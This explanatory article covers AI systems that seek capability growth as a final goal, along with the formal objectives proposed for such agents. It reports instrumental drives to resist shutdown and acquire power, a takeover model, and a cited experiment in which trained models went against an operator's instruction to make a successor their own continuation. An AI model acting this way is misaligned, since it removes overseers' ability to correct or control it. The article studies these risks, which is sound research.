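# Capability growth as an AI's final goal

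## What does it mean for an AI to want growth for its own sake?

A growth goal is an AI's final goal of learning, improving itself or becoming more capable. Most writing on the risks of advanced AI treats these as means to other goals. A system built to make paperclips or win at chess would try to become cleverer because that would help it do its job. Researchers have also proposed making improvement itself the goal, and have written formulas for this. Such an AI would seek capability the way a chess machine seeks wins, even if the capability served no further purpose.

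"Want" and "value" are shorthand here. The law professor Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that readers can take such words as metaphors without weakening the arguments, which require only a system that acts as if it had the goal.

When someone studies Italian to talk with their in-laws, talking with the in-laws is a final goal (many writers say "terminal goal"), which the learner values for its own sake. Studying Italian is an instrumental goal, which the learner pursues only because it helps with something else. The introductory site AISafety.info suggests asking whether the person would stop if they found out that the means no longer served the end. This learner would cancel the lessons if the in-laws turned out to speak perfect English, while a classmate who simply likes getting better at languages would keep coming.

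In the language class, the learner's resources are evenings, tuition money and textbooks. An AI's resources are compute (processing time), energy, matter, data, money and access. Capability is how well the learner performs across a stated range of conversations, which depends on resources but is distinct from them. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number according to how strongly the agent prefers it. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Reward is a signal the agent receives along the way, like the points a language app gives after each lesson, which usually rise with fluency but aren't guaranteed to.

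### Growth as a means

The standard account starts from a chess robot. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. It uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and the first of these is self-improvement. Most of the robot's actions affect one game, but a change to its own software affects every game after it (Omohundro, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot should improve early, because it makes the effort to discover and install an improvement once and benefits for the rest of its life. The robot could also use more computing power, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged.

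Because a software change has lasting effects, the robot also has reason to make it carefully. If an edit subtly altered its goals, everything that followed would go wrong as judged by its current goals. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing their own code, and to protect their utility functions except in a few unusual cases.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the list of drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could therefore still predict some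 of its instrumental ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point central to its restatement of the thesis.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very capable AI might therefore have human welfare, counting grains of sand or its own improvement as its final goal.

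Bostrom's account of better thinking includes a limit that later retellings often omit. Knowledge and intelligence take time, effort, storage and processing, and an agent may prefer to have less of them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own cleverness. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there and digests part of its brain. Under the usual mathematics for valuing information, a fact that will never change any of an agent's decisions has no value to it. Bostrom points out that this mathematics assumes knowledge has no final value. That assumption fails for an agent that wants growth for its own sake, and giving up intelligence as the sea squirt does would simply be a loss to it.

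### Where each agent stops

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) gives a rule for how much an agent should invest in itself. If an AI invests θ units of resources in technology and the technology brings in r(θ) units, the AI has r(θ) − θ left for making paperclips. This remainder is largest where r′(θ) = 1, when the last unit invested brings back exactly one unit. Beyond that point, each additional unit invested would bring back less than one.

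An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. An AI translator has 100 hours of computing time for the year and translates one page an hour. It can spend some of those hours improving its own software. More efficient software frees computing time, so θ hours of improvement yield 10√θ extra hours over the year. Because of the square root, returns diminish from ten extra hours for the first hour of improvement to about half an hour for the hundredth.

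| Hours spent on self-improvement | Extra hours gained | Hours left for translating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 40 | 124 |
| 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 36 | 60 | 124 |
| 64 | 80 | 116 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The translator stops at 25 hours and produces 125 pages. It could become more capable still, and would translate less if it did.

An AI with the same machines might instead value its own capability, measured by the extra hours its software yields. For this AI, every row of the table is better than the row above, so it spends all 100 hours on itself. It then spends the hours it gains in the same way until none are left, for a total of about 262 hours of self-improvement and no pages. If both agents start with 200 hours, the translator still spends 25 on itself and produces 225 pages, while the growth agent spends a total of 400 on itself. Falling returns slow its progress, but it has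 no reason to stop until it runs out of hours, unless the designers write a penalty or a ceiling into the goal.

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" describes the same difference in how a system allocates resources. A rational agent divides its resources so that the last unit given to each part adds equally to expected utility. The translator can spend resources on translating as well as on improving itself, and eventually translating adds more utility than further improvement would. The growth agent divides its resources among memory, learning algorithms, hardware and the like, and spending on any of them is a form of growth.

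The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table, because an agent that wants growth only as a means can still have reason to keep growing for a very long time. If the translation job runs for ten years and an improvement saves the same number of hours each year, the hundredth hour of self-improvement saves about five hours in total, so the translator also spends its first 100 hours improving itself. Anyone watching that year could not tell the two agents apart. Bostrom describes more extreme cases. An agent with fairly unbounded goals, in a position to become the first superintelligence, would value better thinking very highly. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to recheck its count, if checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

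So how much effort the translator puts into improving itself depends on how long the job is, how many resources improvement would take, and whether someone else can do the difficult parts. The growth agent also looks first for the growth that takes the fewest resources, but no fact about the translation job gives it a reason not to grow.

### Would it trust an improved version of itself?

Salib and Gans both argue that an AI might also stop improving itself because it could not count on the improved version to share its goals. They have ordinary goals in mind, mainly making paperclips.

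Salib begins with a common argument about the danger AI poses to humans. Alignment, getting a system to want what its maker wants, is hard. A highly capable system can have any goal, and whatever its goal, it will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. A system more capable than its maker, with different goals, is therefore a danger to its maker. Salib then applies the argument to a case where the maker is an AI. AI1 is a paperclip-making system, and AI2 is its improved successor.

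AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its own goal. But if the goal is "paperclips that I make", AI2 will want the paperclips that AI2 makes, and will be a stronger competitor for the same steel. AI1 could instead give both systems one shared objective, so that a paperclip made by either counts for both. Salib thinks this fails too, because training reinforces whatever earned reward and does not reliably produce a system that values the objective itself. AI1 may have come to value bending metal into clips. AI2, trained on the same objective, may find that casting is quicker and come to value casting, in which case paperclip production goes up but AI1 loses the bending it cared about.

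Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and Salib cites an experiment demonstrating it. An AI earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, in a training environment where keys were scarce. When moved to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest. AI1 would face the same problem if it rewrote its own code, since the rewritten system might end up with other goals, just as a separate successor might. Salib concedes that running the same program on faster hardware is safer, but it could require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and a large enough speed-up might shift the system's priorities.

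Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. Salib thinks seeing the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest, so an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and could improve itself before it could do so safely. It would therefore wait until it could align the improved version. Salib predicts a plateau at roughly human-level capability, at least if the AIs have their way, and suggests they might coordinate to enforce it, for instance by showing one another their code. The plateau would end once an AI solved alignment, because that AI would resume improving itself at once and go as far as it could.

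Researchers have not settled how hard it is for a system to keep its goals as it repeatedly modifies itself. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports formal results on goal preservation for idealized agents under stated conditions, but describes the question as open for improvement mechanisms that are built on language models and revised through many successive updates.

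Even if we grant Salib's premise, much of the argument weakens when the goal AI1 has to protect is growth. If AI1 wants bent paperclips and AI2 casts them instead, AI1 gets nothing it values. But if AI1 wants growth and AI2 is more capable but has lost that goal, AI1 has already got some of what it wanted, the gain in capability that made AI2. More will probably follow, because by Bostrom's thesis AI2 is likely to keep improving itself as a means to whatever it now wants. In the numerical example, a growth agent that accidentally became a translator before investing anything would still spend 25 hours on self-improvement and gain 50, while an agent too cautious to improve at all would gain none. The standard account of growth as a means therefore implies that a growth goal would still be partly served after the agent lost it, unlike the goal of bending metal.

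An agent that expects a long future of growth still has a reason to delay. It would lose a great deal if its successor stopped at the translator's 25 hours, so it might well pause to secure the goal first. It gives up more by pausing than a paperclip maker would, since a paperclip maker can make paperclips in the meantime. But working out how to align a successor is itself learning, so the growth agent would get some of what it wants while it waited.

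All this assumes that the AI values growth wherever it happens. If its goal is "that *I* become more capable", most of Salib's argument applies again. AI1 then places no value on a separate successor's progress, and every copy competes with it for compute. Salib expects goals to usually be self-referring in this way, because training generally has to reward a system for what that system does.

If an AI wants its own capabilities to grow, it matters a good deal what it takes itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that were trained to identify with different things, including their weights, their model family and a goal, and then given influence over a successor. Without that training, the models left the successor to the human operator in 96% of cases and made it their own continuation in 4%. After the training, models that identified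 with something that could pass to the successor made it their continuation about half the time, against the operator's instruction. These models had no growth goal, so the result bears only on identity. But it suggests that training can change what an AI counts as itself, and therefore which successors' growth it would count as its own if it wanted to grow.

The post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs, like people, should not speed up AI progress before alignment is robust, and that doing so would be a mistake for them unless they value acceleration for its own sake. The exception is brief, but it could matter. If most AIs held back for Salib's reasons, the next generation would come from humans and from whichever AIs did not share the worry. An AI that values growth wherever it occurs is an obvious candidate to help build it.

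Some years before Salib, Gans reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model's "jungle" economy, agents differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. An AI that can always use more resources, and for which gaining strength always brings in more resources than it uses up, will become strong enough to take everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI starts with no power of its own. If it switches on the power specialist, the specialist becomes stronger than the paperclip AI and puts all available resources into gaining more power. The paperclip AI would then have no paperclips, when it could otherwise have had some, so it leaves the specialist off. It does switch on research AIs, because they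 accumulate no power and it can withhold resources from them.

Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable, and Gans concedes that much depends on them. If an AI could rewrite itself and keep its original goal, it would not need a separate specialist, and the model would again end in a takeover.

Even if its assumptions hold, Gans's result does little to restrain growth in skill, because the danger it describes does not come from research AIs. An agent that wanted to become better at translation or physics would switch them on freely. Like the paperclip AI, it would refuse to switch on the power specialist, to keep the computing time it needs. An agent whose goal is capability of every kind is harder to classify. In Gans's model, an AI gains power by learning new ways to obtain resources, whether by trade or by violence, and getting better at that is also a gain in capability. Gans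 proves only that an AI that is not a power accumulator will leave the specialist off, and an agent that values every increase in its abilities, including its ability to take resources, may already be one.

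## Which growth goals have been proposed, and how are they written down?

Whether an agent that values growth would also gather power depends on what its goal counts as growth, which researchers have defined precisely in several ways. Under one definition, an agent grows when it finds a shorter description of everything it has seen. Under another, it grows when it becomes more certain which hypothesis about its world is true. A third measures growth by how many different futures the agent could bring about. A fourth, from 2026, rewards learning but penalizes the agent for the resources it uses.

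All of the proposed formulas give their results in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Telling eight equally likely possibilities apart takes three such questions, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot in a room with two lamps can illustrate how the formulas differ. One lamp alternates strictly between on and off, and the other flickers at random.

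### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and does, and spends part of its computing time looking for shorter ways to encode this record. A shorter encoding usually amounts to an explanation. Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write, and it lets a physicist describe a great many falling apples in far fewer bits. The agent earns reward for the bits it saves:

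r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the agent's whole record up to step t+1, and p(t) and p(t+1) are its compression programs before and after the latest round of learning. C(p, h) is the number of bits program p needs to reproduce record h, so the reward is the old program's bits minus the new one's. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over the rest of its life:

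u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) ]

T is the agent's last step, and E[… | h(≤t)] is the average over the ways the world might respond, given the record so far.

Suppose the robot watches the alternating lamp for 1,000 steps and records each one, which takes 1,000 bits. It then notices the alternation and needs only 40 bits to state the rule and the number of steps, so its reward is 960. A shorter statement of the rule might save five more bits, but after that the robot gets no more reward from watching this lamp. It never gets any from the random lamp, because 1,000 random flickers take 1,000 bits to record however long the robot studies them. Sitting in the dark soon stops producing reward too, since the robot quickly has a record it can't compress any further. Schmidhuber calls both complete darkness and white noise boring.

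The two programs have to be compared on the same record, because otherwise a growing record would look like failure. If the robot needs 400 bits for its first 1,000 steps and later, after more learning, 600 bits for all 2,000, its total has risen by 200 bits. But the old program would have needed 800 bits for all 2,000 steps, so the robot has made 200 bits of progress.

Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever it is often wrong. An agent built that way could watch a randomly flashing lamp forever, because it would keep making errors. The 1991 version rewarded improvement in the predictor instead, so the agent seeks out whatever it can learn to predict fastest. Schmidhuber's example is learning to juggle three balls and grinning in the mirror each time they stayed up a second or two longer.

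The reward an agent can get from a given record depends on how well it can learn. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, which could not compress them and so would get no reward. An agent that can search for programs could find a short one that generates all the digits, saving nearly all the space needed to store them. The agent therefore has a reason to improve its learning methods as well as its knowledge. Schmidhuber suggests doing this by installing the formula as the goal of a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful for its goal.

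Schmidhuber meant curiosity to supplement a useful machine's other goals. The real goal of many such systems is to solve problems that someone sets them, and the full reward combines an external part with a curiosity part, for example by adding them. The curiosity part helps because external reward can be very rare. A general enough learner would eventually discover for itself that exploring is useful, but building curiosity in saves a great deal of time for an agent with a limited number of operations per second. Compression progress becomes the agent's final goal only when the external part is zero, and Schmidhuber concentrates on that case in his formal treatment. He also assumes from the start that explaining the record is good, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

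Schmidhuber also aims to explain science and art as by-products of this drive. Physicists design experiments whose results can be compressed by a law not yet discovered, and composers write music with regularities that listeners haven't yet learned. But the formula gives no extra reward when a discovery is also new to others. An agent that works out Newton's law from its own record of falling apples earns the same reward whether or not anyone found it before, and it earns nothing for telling others.

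### Knowledge-seeking agents

Compression progress depends on the agent's particular learning program. A knowledge-seeking agent is more idealised. It starts with every hypothesis it will ever consider and learns by adjusting how much it believes each one. The idea comes from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs a teacher to decide what earns reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removes the teacher by giving the agent the goal of exploring its whole world in the best possible way.

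Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the mathematics in a common notation. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w_ν, the agent's degree of belief in it, and gives a probability ν(e) to the next observation e. The agent's own forecast, ξ(e), is the weighted sum of these probabilities:

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν × ν(e)

After seeing e, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its weights, multiplying each one by ν(e)/ξ(e). A hypothesis gains weight if it gave e a higher probability than the overall forecast did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. In the universal version, the starting weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts at about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit one at about one in a million.

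The 2011 agent, in its entropy version, earns reward for surprise:

u = −log₂ ξ(e)

The agent earns nothing for an observation it was certain of, 1 bit for one to which it gave a probability of one half, and 3 bits for one to which it gave one eighth. This works well in a world without chance. Suppose the robot finds a switch and gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the switch turns on a third lamp and that it does nothing. Each hypothesis makes a definite prediction, so the robot's uncertainty comes entirely from not knowing which is true. When it presses the switch, it earns 1 bit and learns which is true, so pressing again earns nothing.

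The scheme fails with the random lamp. The robot correctly gives each flicker a probability of one half, so it earns 1 bit per flicker for as long as it watches. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same failure, in which noise distracts the agent from finding out which environment it is in. In a simulated grid with one tile that produces random observations, agents with this reward stay by the tile and fail to explore the rest of the grid.

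Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent that seeks information gain instead. This is the drop in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

u = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e), where Ent(w) = −Σ w_ν log₂ w_ν

Ent(w), the entropy of the agent's beliefs, is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight and 1 bit when two share it equally. Information gain is again 1 bit for the switch. It is zero for the random lamp, because the robot already knows that the lamp is random and every hypothesis it still believes gives the next flicker a probability of one half. Then ν(e)/ξ(e) = 1, so the weights and the entropy stay the same.

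Most observations mix noise with information. Suppose another lamp is on either 90% or 50% of the time, the robot thinks both are equally likely, and each look is independent of the last. The robot then earns the following for one look:

| What the robot sees | Probability it gave this | Reward for surprise (bits) | Reward for information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
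| Lamp off | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.35 |
| Average look | | 0.88 | 0.15 |

Only 0.15 of the 0.88 bits of surprise help the robot tell the hypotheses apart. The other 0.73 are noise, which would remain even if it knew which hypothesis was true. As the robot keeps looking, it becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis and the information gain falls towards zero. But the reward for surprise settles at about half a bit per look if the lamp is usually on, and at 1 bit if it is on half the time.

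Each reward for information gain equals the drop in the agent's uncertainty, so the lifetime total can't exceed the uncertainty the agent started with. The robot can get at most 1 bit out of this lamp, and then has to find another question. The reward for a single look can be negative. If the robot is 90% sure that the lamp is usually on and then finds it off, it becomes less sure, for a reward of about minus half a bit. But the average reward the robot expects from a look is never negative.

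Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. For an agent that works for external reward, *AIXIjs* (2017) defines a trap as a state with very low reward and no way out. A knowledge-seeking agent judges a trap by how much it can learn inside. Suppose a cupboard locks behind anyone who enters, and the robot expects to learn 3 bits in there and then nothing more. If it could learn 10 bits in the rest of the room, going in now would gain it 3 bits and lose it 10. It stays out for much the same reason that it ignores the random lamp, because in both places it could go on observing forever without learning anything more.

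If none of the hypotheses the robot took seriously included a lock on the door, it could walk in. Once it had learned everything else in the room, the 3 bits would become a reason to enter. It would also have little reason to avoid a locked library with more books than it could ever read.

Agents that work for external reward do worse here if their designers require a guarantee that they will eventually perform as well as possible in every environment. Such an agent has to keep trying things, including the cupboard, to be sure it isn't missing something better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, given an assumption about the environment, an agent with this guarantee is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-gain agent learns to predict the consequences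 of actions it does not take, so it has another way to find out about the cupboard.

Nobody can build either kind of knowledge-seeking agent exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that for a finite lifetime a program can find a nearly optimal plan by repeatedly revising a provisional answer, but it has no general way to tell when the answer is good enough. Aslanides and colleagues had to shrink the problem to small grid worlds to run experiments. They present the universal agents as models of rational behaviour and do not claim that these agents are practical.

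The goal is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which outcomes are good. A knowledge-seeking agent also avoids the standard reinforcement learning tradeoff between exploring further and exploiting what already works, because its only goal is to explore. According to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, it also behaves as intended when it has access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations and undermines three other kinds of agent.

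### Empowerment

An agent may understand its surroundings and still be able to do very little in them. The robot can predict the alternating lamp perfectly and have no way to turn it off. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of how much an agent could do, which they called empowerment:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is the agent's sensor reading after the last one. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits of information that the reading gives about which sequence the agent took. It depends on p(a), the probabilities with which the agent picks each sequence, and "max" means that empowerment is the largest value that any choice of these probabilities gives. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Here the agent sends a message through the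 world with its actions and receives it with its sensors.

If the robot has a hundred buttons that all do the same thing, its empowerment is zero. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives the robot 1 bit. If the switch works correctly 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the robot has 0.53 bits, and if the switch has no effect on the lamp, it has zero.

When nothing is random, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Klyubin and colleagues calculate this for an agent on an open grid. The agent can sense its own position, and at each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring squares or stays put. In n steps it can reach any of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. In a long corridor one square wide, it could reach only 2n + 1.

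| Steps | Squares within reach, corridor | Empowerment, corridor (bits) | Squares within reach, open room | Empowerment, open room (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.46 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 21 | 4.39 | 221 | 7.79 |

An agent seeking more empowerment would leave the corridor for the room. In a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, the same as in the corridor, to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 46 reachable squares. The squares with the most empowerment also tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, although the agent was given no information about distances.

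The same experiments included a box on the open grid. The agent's five-step empowerment falls as low as 5.86 bits near a box it can't push, because the box blocks a few squares. It rises as high as 7.79 bits near a box it can push, because the agent can choose the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent has no sensor for the pushable box, the figure is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, because empowerment only counts influence that the agent can perceive.

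Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so it can stay high while the agent does nothing. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a measure of possibility, as opposed to actual reward. This makes it an odd growth goal, because it rewards an agent for the level it has reached, whereas compression progress and information gain reward it only while it is still learning. An agent that has reached the open room could stand there with 5.93 bits for good, and it grows only if it can find a way to reach a higher level.

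In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, the same researchers name two ways to do that. The agent can go where its actions have clearer effects, or it can modify its own sensors and actuators, the parts it acts with. Their experiments simulate the evolution of sensors and actuators. They reason that if eyesight takes resources, selection for empowerment would tend to remove the eyes of an animal that lives in total darkness, because the eyes register none of its actions. But if the animal could produce a flash, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing was useful in the ordinary sense.

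Klyubin and colleagues wanted empowerment to replace the utility functions that designers have to invent and adjust for each new task. They took the idea from chimpanzees that seek status, people who seek money, and players of the board game Othello who try to keep as many moves available as possible. Their maxim is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The phrase "everything else being equal" leaves room for other goals that the options might serve. If empowerment is the agent's final goal, it has no other goal for the options to serve, so it collects them without ever having a reason to use them up.

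### Learning with a price on resources

None of these formulas, in its basic form, accounts for the resources the agent uses, but researchers have proposed versions that do. Schmidhuber offers a variant in which halving a compressor's running time is worth as much as saving one bit, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) gives each kind of resource its own penalty weight and includes all the penalties in the goal.

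The reward in this proposal is learning progress, which compares two versions of the agent's predictive model on the same H observations:

r_t = L(θ_old; H observations) − L(θ_new; H observations)

The symbols θ_old and θ_new stand for the model's adjustable numbers before and after one update. L is the model's loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each observation. If the old version gave each of four observations a probability of one quarter and the new version gave each a probability of one half, the loss falls from 8 bits to 4 bits, and the update scores 4.

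Schmidhuber's reward compares the two programs on the agent's past record, including the data they learned from, whereas Csaky's compares them on observations that arrive after the update. The agent therefore gets no credit for memorising what it has already seen, but it has to wait H steps to find out how much an update helped.

The full objective subtracts four costs from the reward at every step:

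J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × (r_t − λ_O C_O(t) − λ_E C_E(t) − λ_C C_C(t) − λ_M C_M(t)) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the agent's life, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less when it is below 1. C_O(t) is the amount of observation at step t, such as the sensor data the agent takes in. C_E(t) is the amount of resources used for acting, such as energy for movement. C_C(t) covers computing, deliberation and learning, and C_M(t) covers maintaining memory. Each λ sets how much one unit of use subtracts from learning progress.

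In Csaky's setup the agent can also change its own limits, including its sensor bandwidth, range of actions and computing capacity. Suppose the robot can choose between three cameras. The invented figures below compare a day with each camera, with every cost already multiplied by its price.

| Camera | Learning progress | Observation cost | Action cost | Compute cost | Memory cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
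| Present | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 16 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Best | 18 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The robot buys the better camera and turns down the best one, which would teach it more but use up everything it gained. The camera is an instrumental goal, since the robot values only the learning. Csaky predicts that agents with this objective will likewise invest in better sensors, actuators and means of communication as long as the gains in long-term learning and control outweigh the resources used. Csaky also suggests that an agent aware of its own limitations might be most curious about what would happen if it lost some of them.

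To make the prediction testable, Csaky defines a score called unification, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as an agent's sensors, actions and communication become less of a bottleneck. Suppose the room can be in eight equally likely states (3 bits of uncertainty) and the robot's sensors always narrow them down to two (1 bit). The sensor part of the score is then 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The hypothesis implies that the score will rise and then level off. An agent that never made a clearly worthwhile upgrade, or that kept upgrading regardless of the resources required, would be evidence against it. Csaky also conjectures that the score could approach 1 in a finite environment where improvements require few enough resources, but does not expect this of real systems.

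The agent is not rewarded directly for unification or empowerment. Csaky expects both to rise because whatever helps an agent learn also tends to give it more useful control, and vice versa. The hypothesis allows for exceptions, such as the alternating lamp, which is easy to predict but impossible to influence. Csaky also predicts that the need to save resources will lead agents to predict better, even without a reward for doing so. Agents that decide at each step whether to look, act or think should beat agents that follow a fixed schedule with the same resources. Private notes should also help an agent with long tasks if it has to keep them short.

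This is a research agenda, and Csaky reports no experiments. The first study would use a grid puzzle with a hidden state, where the agent chooses between observing, acting and deliberating and incurs a penalty for every unit of each. Researchers could then limit what the agent can sense or raise the penalties, and see whether its choices shift as predicted. For now, the claim that investment stops when the penalties outweigh the gains follows from how the objective is written, assuming that the agent optimises it well and that the penalties cover everything the agent uses.

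Csaky's stated aim is to build AI as part of a larger system of people and tools that can sense, understand and do more together. On this view, more raw capability is not enough if the result is hard to steer or poorly matched to what people intend. But the objective contains no term for people. It rewards the agent's own learning progress, and the agent communicates with people when it expects the gain in prediction, control or coordination to outweigh the drawbacks. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) includes people directly in the mathematics by measuring a human's empowerment given a robot's behavior. Someone with four possible actions at each of ten steps has at most 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits of empowerment, and how close they get to that depends partly on the robot.

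### What the proposals are meant to achieve

The designers of these goals wanted growth for reasons of their own, which come down to four purposes:

- Learning without a teacher. Schmidhuber wants agents that go on learning when external reward is rare, and Orseau wants one that never needs it.
- Avoiding a brittle fixed target. Klyubin and colleagues want a measure that designers don't have to rewrite for each task, and Csaky wants the difficulty of an agent's tasks to rise with its abilities.
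- Producing science and understanding. Compression progress is supposed to lead an agent to laws that explain what it has seen, and knowledge-seeking to a true picture of its world.
- Enlarging what people and their tools can do. This is Csaky's main reason for building such agents, and the only one of the four that an agent could not fulfil alone.

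## Can growth be a goal on its own, or must it be growth in something?

If designers tell an agent only to become more capable, they haven't given it a goal it can act on. Capability is always capability at some range of tasks, and a change that helps with one task may do nothing for another. A pianist with a free year could learn the organ or learn to conduct, and "become a better musician" doesn't settle which. The formulas for learning progress and empowerment each specify what the agent should get better at. Schmidhuber's agent gets better at compressing its own record, while an agent that seeks empowerment gets better at changing what its sensors register.

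### Capability at everything

One way around the problem is to ask for capability at everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a maze. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which can't exceed 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, as the weights of the universal knowledge-seeking agent's hypotheses do.

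Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. This weighting ranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight.

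*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. An agent whose goal was to raise this score would therefore give up a very complicated skill for a slight improvement at very simple games. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

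The weights also depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. A machine with the rules of chess built in needs only a short program to describe chess. Suppose an agent can translate text and play chess, and has the resources for one upgrade. Machine A describes translation in 2 bits and chess in 4, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Machine B describes chess in 2 bits and translation in 4, which swaps the weights. The numbers are invented, and real programs would be far longer.

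| Version of the agent | Reward at translation | Reward at chess | Score with machine A | Score with machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| With translation upgrade | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| With chess upgrade | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

The agent turns itself into a translator with machine A and a chess player with machine B. In both cases it has followed the instruction to become as capable as it can, so whoever chose the weights also chose which goal the agent pursues.

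*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no upgrade helps everywhere, whatever weights are given to different environments. Among all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever behave differently, there is an environment that runs normally up to that point, then gives full reward forever to one of them and nothing to the other. For example, a robot that learns to stop walking into walls does worse in a world that rewards walking into walls.

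Leike and Hutter then choose weights that exploit such environments. For example, they put 99% of the weight on a world where the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI, which has the highest possible score under its own weights, then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also show that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

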